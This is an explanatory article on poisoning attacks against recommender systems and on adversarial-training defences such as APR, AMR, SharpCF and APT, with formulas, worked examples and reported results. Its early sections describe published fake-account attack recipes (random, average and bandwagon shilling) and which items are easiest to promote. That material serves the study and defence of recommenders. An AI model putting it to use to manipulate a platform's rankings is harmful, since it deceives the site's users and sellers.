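# Adversarial training of recommender systems: studying attackers and defenders together

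## How recommenders are trained and how fake accounts mislead them

A recommender system ranks the items in a catalogue, such as films, products or news stories, for each user and shows the top of the ranking. Many of these systems use collaborative filtering, which bases recommendations on a record of what many users chose and needs no description of the items. This makes them vulnerable, because on most sites anyone can open an account and add to the record. A seller who registers a few dozen accounts and has them all praise one product adds to the data the recommender learns from. Researchers call this a poisoning attack, which changes what a recommender recommends by adding data to its training set. One defence is adversarial training, in which the operator trains the recommender against a simulated attacker, hoping that a model that withstands the simulation will also withstand real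 attackers. Much of the disagreement in the field concerns this simulated attacker, and whether researchers can design a good one while studying attacks and defences separately.

People usually attack recommender systems for money. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, recall that Sony Pictures admitted in 2001 to promoting new films with quotes from made-up critics, and that eBay users bought good feedback from one another. According to the survey *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (2024), sellers also hire people to post fraudulent ratings for a small fee each, and Amazon and eBay suffer such attacks daily.

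### From a table of clicks to a ranking

Past behaviour is recorded in a table with one row per user and one column per item. Nearly all its cells are empty, and the recommender predicts which empty cells would turn into clicks. Matrix factorisation does this by learning an embedding, a short list of numbers, for each user and each item. The predicted preference of user *u* for item *i* is the dot product of their embeddings, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

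$$\hat{y}_{ui} = \langle w_u, h_i\rangle = \sum_{f=1}^{k} w_{uf}\,h_{if}$$

Here $w_u$ is the user's embedding, $h_i$ is the item's embedding, and $k$ is the length of each. The invented example below uses embeddings of length two. The clicks are the data, and the model computes the scores.

| | Film A (1.0, 0.2) | Film B (0.8, 0.0) | Film C (0.1, 1.0) | Film D (0.0, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (1.2, 0.1) | 1.22, clicked | 0.96, clicked | 0.22 | 0.04 |
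| Ben (1.0, 0.3) | 1.06, clicked | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Cleo (0.2, 1.1) | 0.42 | 0.16 | 1.12, clicked | 0.44, clicked |

Ben has clicked only film A. Of the films he has not clicked, B has the highest score, so the system recommends B. B scores high because Ana clicked both A and B, which gave those films similar embeddings, and Ben's click on A gave him an embedding close to Ana's. The model had no information about what kind of film B is.

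The embeddings start as random numbers, and training adjusts them until the scores fit the clicks. Clicks pose a difficulty, though, since an empty cell can mean that the user dislikes the film or merely that she has never heard of it. If the trainer fills every empty cell with a zero, the model learns to predict zero for exactly the items it will later have to rank. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, avoid this by training on pairs of items. BPR stands for Bayesian Personalized Ranking, and its one assumption is that a user prefers an item she chose to an item she did not. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

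$$\mathcal{L}_{BPR} = -\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(\hat{y}_{ui} - \hat{y}_{uj}) + \lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert^2$$

The sum runs over triples of a user *u*, an item *i* that she chose and an item *j* that she did not. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the difference between the two items' scores into a probability that she prefers *i*. $\Theta$ stands for all the embeddings, and the last term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps them from growing without limit. For Ben, film A and film B, the difference is 0.26, the probability about 0.56 and the loss about 0.57. The loss shrinks as the difference grows.

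There are so many triples that Rendle and colleagues draw them at random and take one small step for each. A step moves the chosen item's embedding towards the user's and the other item's embedding away from it. It also moves the user's embedding in the direction from the other item's embedding to the chosen item's. On a sample of 10,000 Netflix users, embeddings of length 8 trained with this loss ranked films about as well as embeddings of length 128 trained by weighted least squares on single cells.

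Graph-based recommenders such as LightGCN (He, Li and colleagues, 2020) also mix the embeddings of the items a user clicked into that user's embedding, and the embeddings of the users who clicked an item into that item's embedding. They still score by dot product.

### What a fake account does to the embeddings

Suppose an attacker wants people like Ben to see film D. She opens a fake account that clicks D and also A, which Ana and Ben both like. Training on the click on A gives the fake account an embedding similar to theirs, say (1.0, 0.2). The trainer then draws the triple in which this account prefers D to B. One step of size 0.1 moves D from (0.0, 0.4) to about (0.07, 0.41) and B from (0.8, 0.0) to about (0.73, −0.01). Ben's score for D rises from 0.12 to 0.19, while his score for B falls from 0.80 to 0.73. Six such steps put D above B on Ben's list if the fake account's embedding stays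 fixed and no other updates counteract them.

Genuine clicks counteract the fake ones. Ana chose B and not D, so the triple with those two films from her history moves them in the opposite direction, and the attacker needs enough accounts to outweigh users like her. New or obscure items are the easiest to promote because few people have an opinion on them. The attack leaves Ben's own record unchanged. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, conclude more generally that poisoning works mainly through the learned embeddings of users and items.

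Researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and budget. Lam and Riedl distinguish a "push", which gets the target item recommended more often, from a "nuke", which gets it recommended less. A third goal they describe is making recommendations worse across the whole site so that users stop trusting it. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) attributes general sabotage mostly to rival platforms and attacks on single items to individual vendors. Most of the attacks it lists target particular items.

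An attacker rarely sees the training data or algorithm of the recommender she is attacking, called the victim model. She may build a stand-in for it, called a surrogate model, and test her fake accounts there first. Her budget limits how many accounts she can inject and how many ratings or clicks each may carry. *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra, 2020) expresses this budget as a small fraction of the number of genuine users, with a cap on the ratings in each fake profile. Sites can make fake accounts harder to create and use by adding puzzles that block automated sign-ups or by limiting how fast a new profile may grow.

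### The hand-written attacks

The first attacks followed simple rules. Lam and Riedl tested two of them on ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by their research group, where users give films one to five stars. In the random attack, each fake user gives the target film the highest rating and every other film a random rating around the overall mean of 3.6. In the average attack, the other ratings centre on each film's own mean, so the fake users look more like ordinary ones. The attacker also needs to know those means, but many sites publish them.

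*Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) describes a third recipe, the bandwagon attack, which ties the target item to a few bestsellers. Because so many people have rated the bestsellers, a fake profile that includes them resembles many real ones. The attacker in the example above did the same on a tiny scale when she clicked film A. In the version described in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues), the bestsellers and the target all get the top rating, and the remaining ratings are random. The attacker needs no data from the site, since anyone can find out what is selling well.

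The recipes are crude but can work. Lam and Riedl used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They picked 22 target films, from unreleased titles to old favourites, and added between 25 and 100 fake users. One of their two algorithms predicts a person's rating from the 20 most similar users. Before the attack, a user's top 40 recommendations from this algorithm included an average of 0.57 target films. When 100 fake users, a little over one per cent of the user base, ran the average attack, that figure rose by 1,918 per cent, to roughly 11.5. The other algorithm compares items instead of users and was much harder to manipulate. The same attack raised its figure by 117 per cent, from 0.24 to about 0.52.

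Overall prediction accuracy barely changed. Across all 24 experiments, the mean error grew by at most 0.023 of a star, so an operator who watched only that number could easily have missed the attack. Lam and Riedl point out, however, that researchers often treat improvements of about this size as significant. Two things limit what we can infer from these experiments. Both algorithms compare users or items directly and learn no embeddings. Each fake user also rated all the other films in the catalogue, which Lam and Riedl concede would be easy to spot, so real attackers have reason to be more careful.

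### Two kinds of opponent

A hand-written recipe is the same whatever recommender it meets. A more ambitious attacker asks which fake data would do the most damage to a particular model. Wang and colleagues state her problem as a bi-level optimisation, in which the objective depends on the result of a second optimisation:

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_M}\ \mathcal{L}_{attack}(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}_M,\Theta^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Theta^*=\arg\min_{\Theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{rec}(\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{D}_M;\Theta)$$

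$\mathcal{D}$ is the genuine record, and $\mathcal{D}_M$ is the ratings or clicks of the injected users. The budget limits how many users the attacker can inject and how many ratings or clicks each can have. $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$ is the recommender's own training loss, for instance BPR, and $\Theta^*$ is the embeddings learned from the genuine and fake data together. $\mathcal{L}_{attack}$ measures the attacker's success, for instance how high the target item ranks for genuine users. It is called a loss by convention, although the attacker wants it to be large. Because the right-hand problem is nested inside the left-hand one, the attacker would have to retrain the recommender from scratch to learn the effect of changing one click, and there are far too many possible sets of clicks to try them all. Practical methods therefore rely on surrogates and approximations.

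The defender's standard formula comes from a different setting. Deldjoo and colleagues give it in its general form for a classifier, a model that assigns labels to inputs:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in\mathcal{D}}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Each $x_i$ is an input with its correct label $y_i$, $f$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss on a single example. The opponent adds to the input the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, among changes no larger than the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The trainer then looks for the parameters that keep this worst-case loss low, a procedure called minimax training.

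The formula is a defense against evasion, in which an attacker alters the input at prediction time and leaves the training data alone. In the best-known example, adding a faint, carefully computed pattern to a photograph of a panda causes an image classifier that had labeled it correctly to label it a gibbon with high confidence. This attack doesn't carry over directly to recommenders, because their raw inputs are user and item IDs. A slightly brighter pixel still belongs to the same picture, but adding a small number to a user ID gives either a different user or no user at all. Minimax training for recommenders therefore usually adds $\delta$ to the embeddings.

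Poisoning and evasion differ in when the attacker acts. In evasion, which the minimax formula describes, the attacker acts last, perturbing a model whose parameters are fixed and which does not learn from the perturbation. A poisoner acts before training, and the operator's training then carries the damage into the model, as when the fake account pulled film D towards Ben. A defence that works well against one kind of attack may not work well against the other.

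Supporters of minimax training for recommenders argue that fake accounts reach Ben's list only by shifting embeddings, so a model whose rankings survive every shift of size up to $\epsilon$ should also survive poisoning. This holds as long as the shifts caused by poisoning stay within $\epsilon$, but nothing in the formula ties $\epsilon$ to the number of fake accounts an attacker can create. Also, if the training data already contain the poison, the trainer adds $\delta$ to embeddings that the fake accounts have already moved, so the model may learn a wrong ranking that is robust to perturbation. Experiments are needed to show whether these gaps matter in practice.

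### Measuring quality and damage

Experiments need to measure both how well the recommender serves genuine users and how well the attack succeeds. To test the recommendations genuine users get, researchers hide some of each user's real choices, train the recommender on the rest, and check whether the hidden items appear in the user's top-*k* list, where *k* is often 10 or 20.

The hit ratio is the share of users whose list contains the hidden item, when there is one hidden item per user. Recall is the share of a user's hidden items that appear on her list, averaged over users; with a single hidden item it equals the hit ratio. Neither measure takes account of where on the list the item stands. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) does:

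$$\text{NDCG@}k=\frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k},\qquad \text{DCG@}k=\sum_{m=1}^{k}\frac{rel_m}{\log_2(m+1)}$$

The term $rel_m$ is 1 if the item in position *m* is one of the hidden items and 0 otherwise. IDCG is the DCG of the best possible list, so a perfect list scores 1. If there is only one hidden item, the list scores 1 when that item is first, 0.5 when it is third and about 0.29 when it is tenth. For all three measures, higher values mean better recommendations.

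The attacker's success is the target hit ratio, the share of genuine users whose top-*k* list contains the target item. With several target items, one averages over them:

$$\text{target hit ratio@}k=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|\,|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal{U}}|\mathcal{T}\cap L_u|$$

$\mathcal{U}$ is the set of genuine users, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of target items and $L_u$ the list that user *u* receives. If a pushed film appears in 30 of 1,000 users' lists, its target hit ratio is 3 per cent. A lower ratio indicates a better defence against a push only when considered alongside a measure of recommendation quality. A recommender that showed everyone ten random films from Lam and Riedl's catalogue would have a ratio of about 0.3 per cent, but it would be useless. The ratio before the attack also matters, since a popular film may appear in many lists without any help.

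A low target hit ratio also depends on the attacker. Wang and colleagues warn that researchers who study attacks and defences independently may underestimate what an adversary can do. A defence can look strong simply because the attack was not designed with it in mind. An operator therefore needs to decide which opponent to train a recommender against and how to tell whether that opponent is strong enough.

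## Training against worst-case changes to the embeddings

The simulated attacker that researchers use most often changes the embeddings directly instead of creating fake accounts, and the operator trains the recommender to rank well despite the changes. Operators could instead find and delete fake accounts, but a detector needs labelled examples of past attacks or an assumption about how fake accounts behave. Zhang and colleagues point out that when attackers try something new, the detector can miss them and harm genuine users by mistake. Because fake accounts work by shifting embeddings, a recommender that tolerates bad embeddings should withstand attacks its operator has never seen. For that reason, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) call this training the more general defence in *Improving the Shortest Plank*. *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) adds that a few malicious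 users could be enough to do harm, because their clicks cause a model update and even a small shift in the embeddings can greatly reduce accuracy.

### Adversarial Personalized Ranking

Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR) started this line of work. He, He and colleagues (2018) began *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* by measuring how fragile an ordinary recommender is. They trained matrix factorisation with the BPR loss until it converged, added a small vector to every embedding, and checked how well the model still ranked users' hidden choices. On data from Gowalla, a social network where people shared their locations, random changes of length 0.4 cut NDCG by 1.6 per cent, while changes of the same length computed to raise the loss cut it by 21.2 per cent. At length 1, the computed changes cut NDCG by 55.4 per cent, although the model's accuracy on its training pairs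 fell by only 5.1 per cent. He and colleagues thought the model had overfitted, learning a complicated function that matched the recorded clicks but generalised poorly.

APR first trains the embeddings with BPR alone, for 1,000 passes over the data in the original experiments. He et al. see no use in perturbing the embeddings earlier, because a model that does not yet fit the data gains enough from normal training.

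The trainer then draws a BPR triple and looks for the change to its three embeddings that raises the loss most. An exact answer is hard to compute. APR takes one step along the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

$$\Delta_{adv}=\epsilon\,\frac{\Gamma}{\lVert\Gamma\rVert},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{BPR}(\Theta+\Delta)}{\partial \Delta}$$

Dividing $\Gamma$ by its length and multiplying by $\epsilon$ makes the change as long as the perturbation budget allows. This limit applies to each embedding separately. In matrix factorisation, the changes point in the opposite direction to an ordinary BPR update, so the chosen item's embedding, for instance, moves away from the user's.

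Next, the trainer adds the loss under this change to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{APR}(\Theta)=\mathcal{L}_{BPR}(\Theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{BPR}(\Theta+\Delta_{adv})$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the perturbed ranking counts. It differs from the $\lambda$ in the BPR formula, which limits the size of the embeddings. The trainer then holds $\Delta_{adv}$ fixed and takes an ordinary gradient descent step, $\Theta \leftarrow \Theta-\eta\,\partial\mathcal{L}_{APR}/\partial\Theta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. She discards the perturbation, draws new triples and computes a new perturbation. The finished recommender uses the unperturbed embeddings.

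### One training step in numbers

If a user has embedding (1, 0), an item she liked has embedding (0.6, 0.2) and another item has embedding (0.4, 0.5), the two items score 0.6 and 0.4. The liked item leads by 0.2, which gives a BPR loss of 0.598.

Suppose for simplicity that only the user's embedding may change, with $\epsilon = 0.5$. The difference between the two items' embeddings is (0.2, −0.3), so the worst direction is (−0.2, 0.3). Scaled to length 0.5, the perturbation is (−0.277, 0.416), and it moves the user to (0.723, 0.416). The scores become 0.517 and 0.497, so the margin shrinks to about 0.02 and the loss rises to 0.683. In general, the worst shift of the user's embedding reduces the margin by $\epsilon$ times the distance between the two items' embeddings.

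The table shows the effect of the next update, with a step size of 0.1, $\lambda = 1$ and no penalty on the size of the embeddings.

| | Before | After a plain BPR step | After an APR step |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | (1, 0) | (1.009, −0.014) | (1.019, −0.028) |
| Liked item | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.645, 0.200) | (0.681, 0.221) |
| Other item | (0.4, 0.5) | (0.355, 0.500) | (0.319, 0.479) |
| Margin | 0.200 | 0.297 | 0.376 |
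| Margin after the worst shift of the user | 0.020 | 0.088 | 0.153 |

Much of APR's advantage here comes from adding a second gradient, which makes the step longer. A plain BPR step of twice the length would also bring the last figure to 0.153. But the plain step leaves the items' second numbers at 0.2 and 0.5, because this user's second number is 0 and the difference doesn't affect her scores. The perturbed user has a second number of 0.416, so APR pulls the items' second numbers together, and a future perturbation can do less damage.

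The difference grows once the model fits its data well. The strength of a BPR update depends on $1-\sigma(\text{margin})$, which is about 0.018 at a margin of 4, so ordinary training has almost stopped. If the worst perturbation cuts that margin to 2, the factor rises to about 0.119, and the perturbed loss still produces updates more than six times as strong.

The full method perturbs all three embeddings at once. In the example, this lowers the margin to −0.70, which puts the wrong item first, and raises the loss to 1.105. When only the user embedding changes, the margin is a linear function of the shift, so a single gradient step finds the exact worst case. When all three change, their shifts multiply one another, so the step only approximates the worst case. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) takes several steps for this reason.

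### The original experiments

He and colleagues tested APR on three datasets: reviews of businesses on Yelp, images saved on Pinterest, and the Gowalla check-ins. Each had about 730,000 to 1.5 million interactions and 25,000 to 56,000 users. For each user, they hid one chosen item, ranked it among all the items the user had not chosen, and checked whether it appeared in the top 50 or 100. Long lists suit the first stage of a commercial system, which picks a few hundred candidates for a second model to sort.

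After 1,000 passes of BPR, they continued training one copy of the model with BPR and another with APR. The BPR copy hardly improved. On Yelp, the best hit ratio at 100 was 0.1721 with BPR and 0.1881 with APR, and NDCG was 0.0420 with BPR and 0.0470 with APR. Over the three datasets and both list lengths, APR beat BPR by 11.2 per cent on average. It also beat NeuMF, a neural recommender with many more parameters, by 2.9 per cent. APR's gain over BPR was smaller for short embeddings, which have less capacity to overfit. APR with embeddings of length 32 achieved a higher hit ratio than BPR with length 64.

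They then perturbed the finished models. The figures below are the relative loss of NDCG.

| Dataset | BPR, ε = 0.5 | APR, ε = 0.5 | BPR, ε = 2 | APR, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | −22.1% | −4.7% | −63.8% | −31.0% |
| Pinterest | −9.5% | −2.6% | −55.7% | −23.4% |
| Gowalla | −26.3% | −2.9% | −78.0% | −29.2% |

APR clearly does what it set out to do, though the comparison somewhat favors it. He and colleagues noticed that APR makes the embeddings longer, and a shift of fixed length matters less to a long vector. Doubling every number in the worked example keeps the ranking the same but raises the margin to 0.8, of which 0.44 remains after the worst shift of the user. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from scale. He and colleagues answer that scaling alone would not improve predictions of hidden choices, which APR did improve. That is a good argument that the training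 achieves something useful, but it does not show how much of the robustness in the table comes from longer embeddings.

### Perturbing image features

Many shops also recommend products by appearance. They run each product photograph through a neural network trained on images, which outputs a list of numbers called image features, and the recommender combines these with the item's embedding. Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, showed that such a system can be fooled as easily as an image classifier. They changed the pixels of four pictures too slightly for a person to notice, and the recommender no longer ranked the one a user had chosen above the three she had not.

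Their method, Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation or AMR, applies the APR recipe to the features. With $c_i$ for the features of item *i* and $E$ for a matrix that the recommender learns in order to turn features into an embedding, the perturbed score is

$$\hat{y}'_{ui}=\langle w_u,\; h_i+E(c_i+\Delta_i)\rangle$$

The perturbation applies only to the features, leaving the user embedding $w_u$ and the item's own embedding $h_i$ unchanged. The rest of the method follows APR. It pre-trains the model without an adversary, computes the perturbation with one gradient step of length $\epsilon$, and minimizes the sum of the ordinary loss and the perturbed loss.

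Tang and colleagues perturbed the image features for two practical reasons, although perturbing the pixels would have been more natural because the problem came from changes to the pixels. Perturbing the pixels would require training the image network together with the recommender, and the network has so many parameters that it would probably overfit the sparse click data. Each perturbation would also require a slow backward pass through the whole network. With their method, the image network stays as fragile as before, and only the recommender learns to react less to changes in the features.

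Tang and colleagues tested AMR on a small Pinterest sample of 3,226 users and on women's products from Amazon, with 83,337 users. They ranked each hidden item among 999 others. The same kind of recommender without adversarial training had a hit ratio at 10 of 0.1829 on Pinterest and 0.1747 on Amazon, and AMR raised these to 0.2033 and 0.1864. On Pinterest, the hit ratio rose by 74 per cent for items that did not appear in the training data, for which the system has only the picture, and by 6.2 per cent for the others. Under feature perturbations of length 0.1, NDCG on Amazon fell by 30.4 per cent without AMR and by 5.3 per cent with it. Each training pass took about three times as long with AMR.

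AMR trains against a more realistic attacker than APR does, because a seller controls her own product photograph. She would be carrying out an evasion attack without fake accounts, and her edits would reach the recommender only through the image network. *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (2020) tested adversarial training of that network, with AMR among the recommenders. It found that the training preserved or even improved recommendation quality but did not guarantee that attackers could no longer change how often the system recommends a category of products. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a defence that cleans the pictures before the network reads them, and reports that it was more robust than AMR on Amazon fashion data.

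*Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) extends AMR's idea to product descriptions by perturbing image and text features together. It treats every item as a possible target because the trainer cannot know which product a seller will doctor later. Xian and colleagues found that the simulated attacker was too weak, so training against it underestimates the worst case. When the attacker tries to promote an item to many users, one group of users largely determines the change to the image features and a different group the change to the text features, so the two changes pull the item in different directions. Attacks computed for either group alone promoted items considerably more than attacks computed for all users. Xian and colleagues add a term that rewards the simulated attacker when the image and text gradients point the same way, and report better robustness with some loss of recommendation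 quality.

### Replacing the inner step

APR roughly doubles the computation needed for training, because every update needs one gradient to find the perturbation and another to change the embeddings. In *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2023) set out to avoid computing the first gradient. They were concerned less with attackers than with noisy data, such as purchases that end in a return, and with datasets too large for slow training.

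Chen and colleagues first tested whether APR needs its ordinary loss at all. On four datasets they gradually raised the weight of the perturbed loss and finally dropped the ordinary one. Quality improved until the weight reached about 100 and then levelled off. There was no statistically significant difference between using the perturbed loss alone and using both. Tang and colleagues had warned that dropping the ordinary loss might harm results, since users receive recommendations from the unperturbed model. Chen and colleagues found no such harm in matrix factorisation, but they did not test it on image features.

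With only the perturbed loss left, they split it into two parts:

$$\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\Theta+\Delta)=\mathcal{L}(\Theta)+\mathcal{R}(\Theta),\qquad \mathcal{R}(\Theta)\approx\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(\Theta)\rVert$$

The second part, $\mathcal{R}$, is the sharpness, which is how much the loss can rise within a distance $\epsilon$ of the current embeddings. In the worked example it is 0.683 − 0.598 = 0.085. The approximation on the right, $\epsilon$ times the length of the gradient, gives 0.081. Adversarial training thus favours embeddings in a flat region, where all nearby embeddings also have a low loss, over embeddings in a narrow minimum.

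Minimising the length of the gradient directly would require second derivatives, which are expensive. Chen and colleagues use the fact that one training step lowers the loss by roughly the step size times the squared length of the gradient. A loss that is falling fast is therefore a sign of steep ground, and the trainer can measure the fall by comparing the model with its own recent past. Their method, SharpCF, trains with BPR for 200 passes and then minimises

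$$\mathcal{L}_{SharpCF}=\mathcal{L}_{BPR}(\Theta_e)+\frac{\lambda}{|B|}\,\big\lVert \hat{Y}_B(\Theta_e)-\hat{Y}_B(\Theta_{e-3})\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\Theta_e$ is the model at pass *e*, $B$ is a batch of recorded interactions, and $\hat{Y}_B$ contains the model's scores for them. The new term penalises scores that have moved far from their values three passes earlier. The trainer no longer computes any perturbation but has to store three old scores per interaction. For the largest dataset, this is at most about nine million numbers, half as many as the embeddings contain.

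| Dataset | Recall@20: BPR | APR | SharpCF | Seconds per pass: BPR | APR | SharpCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.3025 | 0.3126 | 0.3179 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 17.1 |
| Gowalla | 0.1674 | 0.1784 | 0.1838 | 28.3 | 50.1 | 28.7 |
| Yelp2018 | 0.0591 | 0.0673 | 0.0686 | 45.8 | 88.6 | 46.1 |
| Amazon-Book | 0.0366 | 0.0421 | 0.0451 | 127.8 | 230.1 | 128.9 |

SharpCF is as fast as plain BPR and ranks items slightly better than APR. Chen and colleagues did not attack any of their models, so their results don't show whether SharpCF is as robust as APR. Their evidence for flatness is a set of plots showing how the loss changes as the embeddings move in a random direction, and BPR's curve is steeper than those of APR and SharpCF. This is a mild test, because in the 2018 Gowalla experiment a computed perturbation did 13 times as much damage as a random one of the same length.

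### The gap between this opponent and a real one

In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021) object to this approach mainly because someone who opens an account on a shopping site cannot edit its embeddings. They argue that small parameter perturbations do not match how poisoning works, so the defence performs badly for practical models that fit their training data very well. Such models learn fake clicks as readily as genuine ones.

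The film example shows how the two kinds of change differ. Six updates from one fake account put film D above film B on Ben's list and moved D's embedding by about 0.36, which is less than the $\epsilon$ of 0.5 that He and colleagues recommend. But all six shifts pushed D in nearly the same direction and the model kept them all, while APR computes a new perturbation for each batch and then discards it. An attacker with more accounts could also move the embedding well past 0.5.

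APR's perturbation also differs from real attacks in its aim. It raises the ranking loss as a whole, whereas *LoRec* (2024) notes that real attackers have varied objectives, which weakens adversarial training as a defence. Someone promoting a single obscure product has no reason to make the other recommendations worse. In Lam and Riedl's experiments, fake users multiplied the appearances of target films while the average prediction error barely changed. Zhang and colleagues reply that promotion and sabotage both increase the recommendation error of the users they affect, so lowering the error under perturbation should help against either.

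It is also unclear how large $\epsilon$ should be. He and colleagues chose it using NDCG on held-out genuine choices, and found that quality collapsed when it rose much above 1. Tang and colleagues tuned theirs the same way and chose 0.1 for Pinterest and 1 for Amazon. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) also warns that the strength of the perturbation is hard to control. Tuning this way finds the value that gives the best recommendations when nobody is attacking, but doesn't measure how many fake accounts the model can withstand.

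He and colleagues noted that "robustness" in the literature on recommenders usually means resistance to injected profiles, and called that line of research "orthogonal to our work". Their experiments contain no fake accounts. Later researchers adopted APR as a defence against poisoning, and *Robust Recommender System* (2023), a survey, lists it beside a second family of methods that perturb user profiles instead of parameters. Wu and colleagues' method belongs to that second family. The trainer adds simulated users to the data, as a real attacker would add fake ones.

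## Training with added users in the data

In Wu and colleagues' adversarial poisoning training (APT), the operator creates fake users with ratings and trains the recommender on them along with the real users, rather than shifting embeddings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) also raises the concern behind this method, that most robust training perturbs parameters and leaves the raw data unchanged, which may limit how much robustness it can add.

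### Whose side the added users are on

An operator could add users in two quite different ways, and *Robust Recommender System* gives a formula for each. She could simulate an enemy:

$$\min_{\Theta}\ \max_{|\mathcal{D}_H|\le m}\ \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D};\Theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{D}_H;\Theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_H$ is the ratings of up to *m* hostile users, chosen to make the loss as large as possible. APT replaces the maximum with a second minimum:

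$$\min_{\Theta}\ \min_{|\mathcal{D}_{ERM}|=n}\ \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{D}_{ERM};\Theta)$$

$\mathcal{D}_{ERM}$ consists of the ratings of the *n* users that APT adds. Wu and colleagues call them ERM users, for empirical risk minimisation, because the operator chooses them to minimise the empirical risk, which is the model's average error on its training data. The paper also calls them fake users, and its title refers to fighting fire with fire, but they do not simulate an attacker. APT injects accounts as an attacker would, but does so to defend the model.

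APT is therefore hardly adversarial in the usual sense, because it has no opponent. The operator has no perturbation budget to set and need not worry that her simulated attacker is too weak, but the training also doesn't show her how the model would fare against a strong one. APT is closer to data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with plausible made-up examples. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) interpret it in much the same way in *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*. Chenwang Wu is a lead author of both papers, and the later paper cites the earlier one for the idea that a robust recommender needs more real data. It then adds predicted ratings to the training data when two of three models agree on them.

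*Robust Recommender System* gives a reason to add helpful users rather than hostile ones. Training on hostile users may prepare a model for future fake accounts, but it does not necessarily undo the damage from fake ones already in the data.

An invented example shows how adding helpful users might undo some of an attack's effect. Suppose a recommender predicts a film's rating as the average of its ratings. A hundred genuine users gave the film 3 stars on average and ten fake users gave it 5, so the prediction is 3.18. Among whole-star ratings, an added rating of 3 increases the training error least because it is closest to the prediction. Fifty added users who give the film 3 stars lower the prediction to about 3.13, which removes almost a third of the attacker's gain.

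It works because genuine ratings of this film outnumber the fake ones. If the film is new and has two genuine ratings of 3 and ten fake ratings of 5, the prediction is 4.67. The best-fitting added user now gives 5 stars, and fifty of them raise the prediction to 4.94. The defender has strengthened the attack on the kind of item that attackers find easiest to promote. A real recommender learns from the whole table, where fake users are a small minority, and an operator could forbid added users to rate items with little data, so the example points to a risk but doesn't prove that APT fails. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem on FilmTrust, a small film dataset. Adding only a few of their predicted ratings made the model less robust to an attack whose fake profiles closely imitate real ones, and they suspect that some of the added ratings were fraudulent.

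### Estimating a user's effect without retraining

Choosing which users to add is a bi-level problem like the attacker's, since a candidate's effect appears only after the model is retrained. Wu and colleagues avoid retraining by using an influence function, a tool from robust statistics that estimates how a trained model would change if one example were added to its data. *Influential Exemplar Replay for Incremental Learning in Recommender Systems* traces the use of influence functions in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang.

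Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters after ordinary training on *N* users, and let $\ell(z,\theta)$ be the model's error on the ratings of a candidate user *z*. Adding *z* moves the parameters by roughly

$$\theta^*_{+z}-\theta^*\approx-\frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell$ gives the direction in which the new user pulls the model. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which records how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the shift large where the loss is nearly flat, because the other users offer little resistance there, and small where it curves sharply. Multiplying the shift by the slope of any quantity $R$ then gives the change in that quantity:

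$$R(\theta^*_{+z})-R(\theta^*)\approx-\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla R(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$$

In APT, $R$ is the training error. Training usually minimises this error plus a penalty on long embeddings, so the error alone still has a nonzero slope at $\theta^*$. If training minimised $R$ alone, that slope would be zero, and so would the estimate.

In the film example, a hundred ratings average 3, and one more user gives 5. With squared error, the gradient is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 and the second derivative is 2, so the estimated shift is 4/2/100 = 0.02. Recomputing the average gives a shift of 0.0198. For thirty such users, the estimate is 0.6 and the true shift is 0.46. The approximation is good for one user but gets worse as the operator adds more.

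An APT operator proceeds as follows:

1. She trains the recommender on the data she has, including any poison.
2. For each candidate user, she estimates the effect on the training error.
3. She adds the users who bring the error down.
4. She trains the recommender on the enlarged data.

The added users stay in the data, so the final embeddings are trained partly on them. In Wu and colleagues' published code, the operator sets the number of added users by hand, with a default of 50.

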